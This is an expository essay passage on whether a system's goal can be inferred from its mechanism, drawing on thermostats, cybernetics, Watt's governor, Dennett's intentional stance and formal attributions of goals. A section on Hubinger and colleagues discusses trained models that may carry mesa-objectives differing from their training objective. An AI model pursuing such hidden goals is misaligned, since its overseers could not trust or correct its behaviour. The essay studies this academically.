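# Whether an optimising process's goal can be inferred from its low-level mechanisms

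## What it means to read a goal from a mechanism

Some systems keep reaching the same result despite disturbances. A thermostat keeps a room near one temperature, and a human body keeps itself near 37 degrees. People usually describe such systems by their goals, meaning what they are for or tend to bring about. Engineers and physiologists can also describe a system's mechanism without mentioning goals, by listing its parts, the connections between them and the rules by which the parts change state. The condition of one part at one moment, such as a voltage or a firing rate, is a low-level state. Whether anyone can infer the goal from the mechanism is a question in the philosophy of mind and of biology, and a practical one for neuroscientists who record from brains and computer scientists who look inside trained neural networks.

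The thermostat is the usual small example. In 1883 Warren Johnson patented an electric room thermostat. According to Johnson Controls' *Our Founder*, one wire of its circuit ran to the fixed end of a strip made of two metals, and the other ran to a cup of mercury. Changes in air temperature moved the strip's free end into or out of the mercury, which closed or opened the circuit. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a later household version that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is.

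Suppose a thermostat with a bimetallic strip is set to 20 degrees Celsius, and an engineer has logged every voltage in it and the bend of the strip for a year. The log shows that the circuit closes at one bend and opens at another, but it doesn't include the 20-degree setting or anything about a room. The engineer needs to know how much each metal expands to convert a bend into a temperature, and has to trace the wires to a furnace to learn that closing the circuit produces heat. This would have been harder with Johnson's first installation, where the wires led to a bell. According to WSJ Society's *W. S. Johnson First Patented Invention*, the bell rang in the basement and the school janitor then moved the damper, so the loop that controlled the classroom's temperature included a person. Even after tracing all this, the engineer would still have to get from "the room stays near 20 degrees"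 to "the thermostat is there to keep the room near 20 degrees".

### Three senses of "goal"

Part of the difficulty is that "goal" can mean three things. The design goal is what someone built, trained or selected the system to bring about, which for the thermostat is a room at 20 degrees. A represented goal is a condition encoded in the system that it uses to steer its behaviour, and the dial's position is the obvious candidate. The target is the state, or set of states, that the system reliably reaches, whether or not anyone intended it. In a working thermostat the three agree to within a degree, so nobody needs to distinguish them.

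A wiring mistake can make a thermostat's target differ from both its dial setting and its manufacturer's intention. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and the furnace, left on for good, would bring the room to 35. The room temperature *T* changes at a rate *k*(5 − *T*) with the furnace off and *k*(35 − *T*) with it on, where *k* depends on how leaky the house is. With correct wiring, the room cycles between 19 and 21. If an electrician swaps the leads, the heat comes on above 21 and goes off below 19. A room that starts at 22 then heats up to 35 and stays there, and a room that starts at 18 cools to 5. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed, the dial is still set to 20, and the manufacturer still meant it to keep rooms comfortable, but the target is now a pair of temperatures nobody wants, 5 and 35.

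Faults can also lie outside the device. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he wondered which of his thermostats had the temperature wrong, but both were right and a water valve had stuck. He also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, and is inclined to say that it still "knows" whether the room is too cold, since that way of talking helps a repairman. He justifies this by saying that people may distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. But calling the system "broken" already assumes a design goal, because voltages by themselves can't be broken.

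A mechanism can also be reused for a different purpose while working correctly. Watkins (1870), in *Improved thermostat fire-alarm*, used a thermostat as a fire alarm thirteen years before Johnson's patent, with a screw to set the temperature at which it would go off. Maxim (1894), in *Thermal alarm*, used a single bar of brass and steel for two purposes. At 80 degrees Fahrenheit, the bar's pointer touched one contact and rang a bell in the building's office, so that someone could turn down the stove. At 100 degrees, it touched a second contact as well and rang a bell in the room itself, since by then there was probably a fire. The bar bends according to the same law in both uses, which differ only in what the wires connect to.

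| | Design goal | Represented goal | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | Room at 20 °C | Dial at 20 | Room between 19 and 21 °C |
| Leads swapped | Room at 20 °C | Dial at 20 | Room at 5 or at 35 °C |
| Furnace wires cut | Room at 20 °C | Dial at 20 | Room at 5 °C |
| Reused as a fire alarm | Maker: a steady room. Installer: a warning | Dial at 60, as a limit | None that the device brings about |

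The fire alarm makes even the represented goal look doubtful. The same dial, in the same kind of state, marks a temperature to reach in the heating system and a temperature the building should never reach in the alarm. What the dial of an ordinary thermostat encodes is also unsettled. McCarthy's simplest description gives the thermostat three beliefs (too cold, too hot, OK) and the goal that the room be OK, and doesn't mention a specific temperature. A slightly richer one gives it a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy found it unclear which description was better, even though he knew exactly how the device worked.

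### Optimising, and being optimised for something

Targets are the easiest of the three to define without reference to anyone's intentions. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, treats optimising as a kind of motion. An optimising system tends to move from anywhere in a set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. This movement is the optimising process, and the target set is called an attractor in the mathematics of dynamical systems.

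A ball in a valley counts as an optimising system, but only weakly. Colliding billiard balls do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit. A bottle cap, a standard problem case for such definitions, keeps water in a bottle but fails Flint's test because the target set is no smaller than the basin and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. These requirements also deal with a worry in the reference page *Defining optimization*, that one could call any outcome the thing a system was optimising for.

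Flint's most exact example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from an estimate *x* = 1 and lowers the objective function (*x*² − 2)², which gives every estimate a score, by repeatedly subtracting a thousandth of the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2). If someone overwrites *x* with a small positive number while the program is running, later steps carry it back to √2. Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin, but this is too broad. A small negative number leads to −√2, which is an equally good minimum. Zero stops the program because the slope there is zero, and beyond about 22 in either direction each step overshoots by more than the last. The error doesn't undermine the definition, but it shows that even when the objective function is written in the code, a reader also needs the starting estimate to know which root the program will return.

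The definition applies to a whole system, so the room, furnace and thermostat optimise together. Flint thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part is doing the optimising, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The reference page *Optimizer*, by contrast, proposes a test for locating the optimising. If two states differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to the target, that is good evidence that the optimising happens in that region. In the heated room, though, the test picks out too much, because a dead thermostat or a dead furnace would stop the room from reaching 20 degrees.

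A better clue is what Flint calls retargetability, meaning that a microscopic change gives the system a new target and leaves it working just as well. Altering a few memory registers sends a vase-carrying robot to a different spot, but no comparable change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because retargeting it would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. A small part that redirects the whole system, such as a thermostat's dial, is a fair candidate for a represented goal. Neither retargetability nor a system's motion reveals the design goal.

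*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do, which it calls the system's purpose, from what the system optimises for, which it calls the system's goal. A bottle cap is optimised to hold water in a bottle, because people searched through possible tools for one that would do so, but the cap doesn't optimise for anything. The paper's standard for an optimiser is much stricter than Flint's. The system must search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. A thermostat fails this standard because it only compares a reading with a setting and does no search. The square-root program meets both this standard and Flint's.

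This disagreement is partly about terminology, but the two standards require different evidence. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure rather than its input and output, so an observer has to look inside the system. An observer can apply Flint's test from outside, by disturbing the system and watching where it ends up.

### Marr's three levels

Looking inside a mechanism also has limits, and the best-known statement of them is in Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr held that one can understand an information-processing machine at three levels. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. The middle level covers the procedure, including how the machine encodes its inputs and outputs. The bottom level covers the physical material.

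Marr's example is a cash register. The reason it adds prices rather than multiplying them has to do with what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, nor does splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. These four rules don't quite define addition, although Marr calls it a theorem that they do. A register that combined prices *x* and *y* into the cube root of *x*³ + *y*³ would obey all four, but would charge about 4.50 for two items priced 3 and 4. With one more rule, such as that a one-penny item always raises the total by a penny, the rules do define addition for whole-number prices. So even a careful list of a task's requirements can fit more than one function.

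Below that level, the same task can be done by different procedures and in different materials. The register may use ordinary decimal digits and carry from right to left, and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure. Marr mentions a machine for playing noughts and crosses that two programmers built out of wooden toy parts. A complete description of the wood could cover every joint without mentioning the game or showing what the machine shares with an electronic one that plays the same way. The reasons for adding prices are even further removed from the mechanism, because they depend on the shop and its customers rather than the register's wiring.

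Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. The wiring of cells in the retina can explain how they respond to light, but we need the mathematics of image filtering to explain why each cell responds to a circular patch of the visual field, with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects.

Marr did not claim that his levels are fully independent. In a 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, he called them (there were four at the time) "nearly independent". Asked in the closing chapter of his later book whether they really are, he answers "Not really", though he adds that the top level is rather independent of the others because the task alone determines it. He also compares the levels to the temperature of a gas and the motions of its particles, which are different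 descriptions that must in principle agree. So a complete account of the hardware can leave the goal unstated and still be compatible with only one goal.

### Determining a goal and discovering it

Whether the low-level facts determine the goal is a separate question from whether anyone could infer the goal from them. In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an observer who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis uses the observer only to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?" He assumes that they do, in the sense that two physically identical Karls could not want different things.

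Lewis seems to answer yes to the question about mechanisms, but he counts a wide range of things as physical facts. His observer is given Karl's whole physical history and the causal dependences, meaning what would have happened had things been otherwise. Suppose two thermostats are identical down to the last atom, but one is on a living-room wall and the other is in a warehouse, where it rings a fire bell. The facts inside the casings cannot settle what each device is now for, but perhaps the low-level facts can if they also include the wires, the building and what the installer did. Much of the disagreement about goals and mechanisms is about which facts to count as low-level.

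Discovering the goal is harder, even for someone who has drawn the line in the right place. Lewis remarks that a real investigator has only some of the facts, and limited intelligence and memory to apply to them. McCarthy considers a computer program whose complete listing is available. Its behaviour in any environment follows from the listing, but a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, the program's present state may be impossible to observe directly, and no finite number of runs will establish a general statement about what it does. For these reasons, he describes programs by beliefs and goals even when their construction is fully known.

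Whether a given method succeeds is a narrower question. Recording from one neuron at a time, or removing one component and watching what fails, may miss a goal that a better analysis of the same measurements would find, so such a failure should first cast doubt on the method. Successes can also be hard to interpret. An investigator who already knows that a device is a thermostat will find the set point quickly, but it is hard to tell afterwards how much of the finding came from the voltages and how much from that prior knowledge.

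### Four views of what fixes a goal

One view locates a system's goal in its control mechanism, specifically in the feedback by which a departure from some condition triggers its own correction. A second view is that a system has whatever goal an observer must ascribe to it to predict its behaviour well. A third is that a thing's goal depends on its history, and is either what its designer meant it to do or the effect that explains why natural selection kept it. A fourth is that self-organising systems, whose order comes from interactions among their parts without a plan or selection for that order, have goals of their own in the states they maintain.

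## The view that the goal is in the control mechanism

By the 1940s many scientists distrusted the idea of purpose because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that purpose doesn't require this. A target-seeking torpedo turns left because of a signal reaching it now, not because of its later collision with a ship. On their account, the torpedo is purposeful because its steering is controlled by its present error, the difference between its current state and the final one. The idea came out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft device that would predict where a plane would be when a shell arrived.

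Purpose in this sense differs from a design goal. Reaching a goal is built into the way the torpedo works, but not into the way a clock, a gun or a roulette wheel works. Clockmakers have a purpose in making clocks, but a clock's hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun serves its owner's purposes, but the owner can fire it at random. The makers of a roulette wheel want its motion to have no goal.

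The view's main attraction is that a goal located in a mechanism exists before the system reaches it, even if it never does. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but corrects its course too strongly. It overshoots, swings back harder, overshoots again and finally misses. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. In both cases an observer can say what the system failed to do, which would be impossible if its goal were whatever state it ended up in.

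"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses a "behavioristic" method, which relates a system's outputs to its inputs and deliberately leaves out its structure, so it doesn't quite place the goal in the control mechanism. It is also inconsistent about whether purpose needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but counts a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful even though no signal from the frog corrects the strike once it has begun. The evidence that no signal does so is that nerve impulses probably can't travel from eye to brain to muscle quickly enough, so even this behavioristic account needed some knowledge of the snake's nervous system to rule out feedback.

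### The loop and its reference value

In a feedback loop, a sensor produces a signal *p* that depends on some quantity, such as the temperature of a room. A comparator subtracts *p* from a reference value *r* to give the error. The error drives an output, such as heat, which changes the quantity and so changes *p*.

Suppose a heater raises a room above the outdoor temperature *d* by *G* degrees for each degree of error, and its sensor reads correctly. The room settles where *p* = *d* + *G*(*r* − *p*), which gives *p* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*). If *r* is 20, *G* is 99 and *d* is 5, the room settles at 19.85 degrees. If the outdoor temperature then rises by 5 degrees to 10, the room settles at 19.90, which is 0.05 degrees warmer.

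The steps of a control loop are described in order, but they all happen at once. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, gives the example of blood glucose, where the error changes the glucose level while the glucose level changes the error. A sugary meal therefore disturbs the controlled quantity. The body's response to the meal depends on how far the glucose level already is from its reference, so it isn't fixed.

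An engineer who opened the heater could find the reference value by looking for a point where two signals combine with opposite signs, one that follows the room's temperature and one that stays constant. If the engineer then lowers the constant signal from 20 to 18, the room's temperature falls from 19.85 to 17.87. Halving the heater's strength barely changes the temperature but lets the weather affect it more. The engineer can therefore distinguish the part that sets the temperature the room settles at from the part that determines how much the weather changes it.

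However, this procedure finds a reference for a signal. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, the room again settles at 17.87 degrees, while the reference is still 20. To convert the reference into a room temperature, the engineer has to know how the sensor's reading relates to the room's temperature, just as the engineer with the bimetallic strip had to know how much each metal expands.

### Powers's test

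William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, built a theory of behaviour on loops of this sort. In his theory, living things control their perceptions of the world by varying their actions as much as necessary. Powers (1990), in *DEMO1*, explains that actions must vary because disturbances are unpredictable, so outside a laboratory no single action will always produce the required result. A psychologist who catalogues actions will therefore miss what those actions keep constant.

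His test for the controlled variable checks for that constancy. An investigator guesses which quantity a system controls, applies a disturbance that ought to change it, and calculates how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the actual change is much smaller, the investigator keeps the guess. The investigator then checks that the system's own output opposes the disturbance, and that this opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the quantity. Without those checks, a thick stone wall would pass as a temperature controller, because it keeps a room's temperature from changing much over a day.

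Several quantities may stay constant together. Someone who keeps a cursor on a stationary mark might be controlling the cursor's position on the screen or its distance from the mark. An investigator can't tell which by pushing the cursor, but can by moving the mark. The test rules out candidates one at a time, and only those the investigator has thought of.

The test can recover the heater's reference value from outside. A five-degree rise outdoors moved the room by 0.05 degrees, so 1/(1 + *G*) is 0.01 and *G* is 99. Putting that back into the equation gives *r* = 20. The calculation assumes that the sensor is accurate and that heat rises in proportion to error, which an engineer could check by opening the case. The heater is the strongest example for this view because intervening from outside and tracing the circuit give the same number.

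It is less clear whose goal the number is. Thomas Johnson, a robotics researcher at the University of Manchester, notes that in ordinary control engineering a user supplies the reference from outside, as with a thermostat, whereas Powers's theory places it within the system. But what counts as within the system depends on where its boundary is. In a diagram in Richard Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, the control system is the nervous system, and the organism's muscles are part of the environment. If a thermostat's boundary is its casing, the dial is inside the system, but the reason for the dial's setting lies with the person who turns it.

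### Plasticity and persistence

In the decades after the Second World War, Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define what makes a system goal-directed, whatever it is made of. Nagel's two main criteria were plasticity and persistence. A system shows plasticity if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It shows persistence if changes within it compensate for disturbances that would otherwise divert it from the goal. The biologist E. S. Russell had already stated the idea in a text republished as The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*: "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it".

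Sommerhoff added an account of how the compensation comes about, which he called directive correlation. When the temperature outside falls, a body loses heat faster, but it also starts to shiver, which produces heat. Both effects come from one earlier event, the fall in temperature, and they offset each other closely enough to keep the body's temperature steady over a range of possible falls. The range matters because a match for only one fall could be luck.

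Both criteria are close to Flint's definition of an optimising system, and they wrongly include some of the same cases. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. The pendulum comes to rest at the same point from many starting positions, and does so again after a push, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem.

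Nagel answered by requiring that the quantities be independent of each other. In a pendulum, the displacement fixes the force pulling the bob back, and nobody can change one without changing the other unless they rebuild the pendulum or alter gravity. A room's temperature doesn't fix what the furnace does in this way, so a separate mechanism has to connect the two. At 15 degrees the furnace may be on, or it may be off because someone has cut its wires or swapped the leads.

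This gets the right answer for the pendulum, but it relies on a distinction between laws and arrangements. If the wiring is held constant, the room's temperature fixes the furnace's state as strictly as displacement fixes the restoring force. A defender has to say that the wiring is an arrangement, which could easily have been different, while gravity is a law. That seems reasonable for thermostats. In a cell, where the connections are chemical, it is harder to say which dependencies are arrangements. Bedau instead appeals to value, which a list of voltages would not include.

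### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor, the best-known critic of the 1943 essay, argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that its definitions were far too loose. The essay defines "behavior" as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the system reaches a definite "correlation" with another object or event, without explaining what "correlation" means. Two things may be correlated simply by standing in some relation to each other. On that reading, every process would have a goal, because every process ends with its parts in some relation to something.

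He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a sequence of events in an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Why say that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, rather than to explode or use up its fuel?

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (October 1950). Taylor granted that they had removed some of the difficulties and were right to complain that he had offered no account of purpose himself. He then gave one based on desire and belief, using "belief" broadly enough to cover a man who sits down without thinking on a chair that then collapses.

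The feedback loop answers the question about the torpedo fairly well. If the ship changes course, the torpedo turns in the direction that reduces the error. If the fuel supply changes, nothing in the steering compensates to make sure the tank ends up empty. The torpedo therefore uses up fuel without controlling for that result, and an investigator can establish this by experiment without asking what the navy wanted.

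Taylor's lasting objection is about goals whose object doesn't exist. Suppose one person feels along an empty, dark shelf for matches and another for a torch. Neither can reach a correlation with the object they're looking for, yet they have different goals. The 1943 definition likewise implies that a torpedo fired into an empty sea has no goal until a ship appears.

The obvious way to account for a goal whose object doesn't exist is to locate the goal inside the control mechanism. If a torpedo steers by sound, its reference condition may be that the noise is equally loud on the left and the right, and the circuit contains that condition whether or not there is a ship. Perry gave a similar definition earlier, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). He held that an action is purposive when it occurs because it fits what the agent expects, and an expectation can exist without its object.

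The repair has a drawback. A decoy that makes the right noise cancels the torpedo's error as well as a ship does, so the circuit alone establishes only the goal of "equal loudness". Something else has to establish that the goal involves a ship. Similarly, a neuroscientist might find that a different brain state steers each of the two people at the shelf, but pointing to a feedback loop doesn't explain why one state is about matches and the other about a torch.

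### Bottle caps and livers

In 2018, Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* made the argument for looking inside again, this time about software. People who train a neural network to control something select the version that scores best, and that version may do some optimising of its own without their knowing. Filan wanted a definition that would let them detect this from the program's code before running it. Defining an optimiser as something that is easier to predict from its goals than from its mechanics did not help him, because anyone with the code can predict the program from its mechanics.

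Filan was arguing against a different definition, which says that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle lid meets this definition because much more water stays in the bottle with the lid than without it, but the lid is just a rigid object produced by somebody else's optimising. In case the lid seems too simple to count, Filan also gave the example of his liver, which is complicated but isn't optimising his bank balance. The liver meets the definition because without it he would be dead and earning nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is even hard to think of anything the liver could do that would leave him with more money.

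The definition also wrongly excludes some optimisers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later note by Filan, borrows a device from the philosophy of free will to construct optimisers that make no difference to the outcome. For example, suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and a backup would take over if it disappeared. The room is no better off for having the first thermostat, even though that thermostat is controlling the temperature.

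One reader of the bottle-cap post proposed a remedy similar to the feedback loop, in which an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect the sensing to the acting so that some quantity tends to rise. A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition because it senses nothing. A liver does sense blood, but it isn't optimising a bank account because it has no access to one. Both judgements depend on what information reaches the part that acts, which can't be learned by comparing outcomes from outside.

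Filan didn't offer a definition, but he thought the right one would refer to a system's internal workings, as when a programmer sees from the code that each step of a procedure slightly improves its score. In a later review of the post, he still held that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", but said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found the definition he asked for. His counterexamples are good evidence that a system's effects alone don't determine its goal, but weaker evidence that its mechanism does, since one could also explain the lid and the liver by their histories, as he partly does.

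### Evaluating an objective and merely fitting one

Hubinger and colleagues discussed the bottle cap in their 2019 paper, which was mainly about machine-learning systems that people might train in future. Their central worry was that a trained model might itself be an optimiser and have goals that differ from those used to select it, and Filan (2021) later interviewed Hubinger about this. They distinguish such a model's mesa-objective, which it explicitly evaluates when choosing what to do, from its behavioural objective, which is the one its behaviour fits and the one an ideal method of inferring objectives from choices would recover.

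Two programs for a heater show the difference. One uses a table that tells it to add 20 degrees of heat when it is 0 degrees outside, 15 when it is 5, and 10 when it is 10. The other predicts that adding *h* degrees of heat when the outdoor temperature is *d* will bring the room to *d* + *h*. It scores every possible *h* by −(*d* + *h* − 20)² and picks the one with the highest score. The two programs give the same outputs at these outdoor temperatures, so anyone watching would credit both with the objective of a room at 20 degrees, although only the second calculates a score.

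The two programs respond differently to being modified. Changing the 20 in the second program's formula to 18 lowers every later choice by two degrees. A programmer has to rewrite the first program's whole table to get the same result. A network that had learnt something like the table might also behave unpredictably at −10, because it never needed that entry.

By this standard, even the feedback heater, which has an explicit reference value, has no mesa-objective, because like the thermostat it does no search. So people who agree that a goal is in the mechanism can disagree about what to look for there. Powers would look for a comparison between a perception and a reference, and Hubinger and colleagues would look for a search guided by a score. Either is easier to find in a ten-line program than in a trained network, whose parts are unlabelled.

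### Watt's governor

Some devices regulate well and seem to contain neither. James Watt's governor for the steam engine has a vertical spindle, which the engine's flywheel turns, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in 1995 as a model of how minds might work without representations. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* sets out van Gelder's argument and replies to it. Van Gelder imagines a rival governor that a programmer might design. It measures the flywheel's speed, compares it with the desired speed, and starts again if they agree. If they don't, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed, works out how far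 to move the valve, and moves it. Watt's device does the same job without these steps. Its arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and van Gelder concludes that "representation" is the wrong concept for describing them.

Bechtel answers that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Watt added the arms because a spinning wheel can't open a valve directly, and the linkage uses their angle as a stand-in for the speed. Van Gelder objects that the arms always lag behind a changing speed. Bechtel takes this to mean only that they sometimes misrepresent it, as any representation can. Bechtel seems to have the better case about the arm angle, but he has only identified the sensor. The programmer's governor also had a desired speed, and Bechtel doesn't identify a part of Watt's governor that represents one.

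A target speed would be hard to find in the parts of a centrifugal governor. If the spindle turns at the engine's speed, ω, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical that satisfies ω² cos θ = *g*/*l*, where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *l* is the length of the arms. Arms half a metre long settle at 30 degrees when the engine makes about 45 turns a minute, at 45 degrees when it makes 50, and at 60 degrees when it makes 60. If the valve is fully open when the arms hang straight down, shut when they reach 60 degrees, and closes evenly in between, its opening is 1 − θ/60. An engine whose load needs a half-open valve will then run at about 45 turns a minute.

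The equation for the valve's opening doesn't settle whether 45 turns is the governor's reference value. One can write it as ½ + (30 − θ)/60, which describes a device that aims at 30 degrees, and so at 45 turns, and adds a correction to a half-open valve. One can also write the same equation as (60 − θ)/60, which describes a device that aims at 60 turns and always falls short. In the heater, tracing the wires would settle the matter because a separate signal carries the reference, but the governor has only the linkage.

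Gravity also affects the speed. On the Moon, the same governor would hold the valve half open at about 18 turns a minute. The speed therefore depends on the length of the arms, the linkage, the load on the engine and the strength of gravity.

A defender can point out that some governors have a screw that adjusts the linkage and so changes the speed at which the engine settles. The screw passes the retargeting test, as a thermostat's dial does. Other governors have a more definite reference. James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), distinguished devices like Watt's, which let the speed rise a little when the driving power rises, from those that restore the same normal speed each time. The second kind keeps increasing the resistance while the engine is too fast and decreasing it while the engine is too slow. The resistance stays constant at only one speed, so the mechanism singles out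 a value even if no part of it stores that value.

On that defence, a goal need not be a separate part, and the mechanism only has to fix the value at which correction stops. This weaker requirement is sensible, but many more systems meet it. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, derive equations in which Watt's governor "perceives" and "acts" to reduce its prediction errors, using a model of the steam engine. They conclude that such a model is an implicit description for an observer, not something the governor contains. They also warn that virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, which would include the pendulum.

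## The view that a goal is an interpretation of behaviour

An observer can describe almost anything as reducing its errors, so one response is to ask when such a description is worth giving. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) considered how someone might predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the person works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but involves far too many variables. From the design stance, the person assumes that each part works as designed and traces the steps of the program. From the intentional stance, the person assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and looks for the best move. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess programs of the time, which had become too complex even for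 their designers to follow.

A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, so people mostly use the physical stance to deal with breakdowns. An intentional-stance prediction can also fail when nothing has broken, because a program may run exactly as designed and still miss the best move.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned this method of prediction into an account of what beliefs and desires are. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires in the full sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. A chess computer therefore has the goal of winning if people can predict its moves well by treating it as trying to win, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" has that goal.

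An observer using the stance ascribes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. On an unfamiliar planet, Dennett would start with what helps or endangers the creatures there, assuming that natural selection has given them suitable responses. So the observer may be relying on an assumption about the creatures' history before making any predictions.

### Why look at behaviour rather than parts

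Dennett imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement and vocal vibration as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, even though all their predictions come true. The possible movements all achieve the same thing, though they may have little in common physically.

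On this view, an investigator should start looking for the broker's goal in his behaviour, even though low-level states cause everything he does. No brain state is a desire for shares on its own. The investigator first has to find that treating the broker as wanting shares predicts what he does, and can then interpret some internal state as representing that desire because of its role in regulating his behaviour. For Dennett, a thermostat's states are about a particular boiler only because the thermostat is attached to that boiler, and someone could rewire it for another job, as with the fire alarm.

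On this view, a neuroscientist who found no brain state corresponding to a goal would not have shown that the person lacked the goal. Dennett expected some such correspondence to exist, perhaps through a language-like code in the brain, but treated this as a separate hypothesis that could be false.

Daniel Dennett thought that mechanisms matter more as systems become more versatile. Suppose a thermostat gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do if someone rewired it, until in practice only one interpretation fits.

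The Martian argument seems weaker as an argument about what determines a goal. Anyone who can predict the broker's finger movements from physics can also calculate what the market would have done if the fingers had moved differently. The pattern therefore follows from the low-level facts, as long as those facts cover the telephone and the stock exchange. The Martians have a problem of discovery, because they have no reason to look for the pattern.

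### Every system has some goal

One worry is that the intentional stance works on everything. Dennett considered the lectern he was speaking from, which could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The lectern's behaviour fits this description, but Dennett excluded it because the description added no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and had chosen the desire to fit.

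In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that a goal can be attributed to every system in their framework. Each system gives an output and receives an input at each time step, possibly with some randomness, and its internal workings are ignored. To attribute a goal, an observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's outputs and also produces a success signal, which the system can't see. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs as well as its goal, so it need not resemble the real one.

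Every system has at least one permissible attribution, since an observer can imagine an environment where all behaviour succeeds equally often. A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that a behaviour meets this requirement for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if it is optimal then they are too, so it can't be the only optimal behaviour. For any deterministic behaviour, the observer can imagine an environment where any departure from it makes success impossible, but the goal attributed is then just to do what the system already does.

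The proofs are in a sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which also questions whether behaving optimally for some task distinguishes agents from non-agents. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank the permissible attributions, and suspect that a ranking will have to account for systems' limited resources.

Limited memory is enough to change the result about determinism. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always turns takes the wrong exit, and one who never turns misses both, but one who turns with probability one half at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. Without memory, the driver can only do best by choosing at random. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle, which decision theorists call the absent-minded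 driver.

In this framework, the beliefs an observer attributes to a system depend closely on the goal the observer attributes to it. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step and entering world X. Otherwise it fails and enters world Y, and it can't tell which world it is in. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. The system should choose B, because it only needs another success if the first step failed. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that the system was sure it was in Y, although X is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues prove that, for systems without resource limits, an observer can always attribute beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. But the observer may have to treat the system as also learning that it has not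 yet succeeded, even if it has.

### Interpreting internal states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which someone receives clues about the hidden state of a world and earns rewards that depend on that state and on their action. The system is a machine whose internal state *m* determines its output, and each input moves it to a new state, possibly at random.

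An interpretation assigns to each internal state *m* a set of probabilities ψ(*m*) about the hidden state of an imagined world. It has to meet two conditions:

1. When an input moves the machine from *m* to *m*′, ψ(*m*′) must be the result of updating ψ(*m*) by Bayes' rule, given that input and the machine's action.
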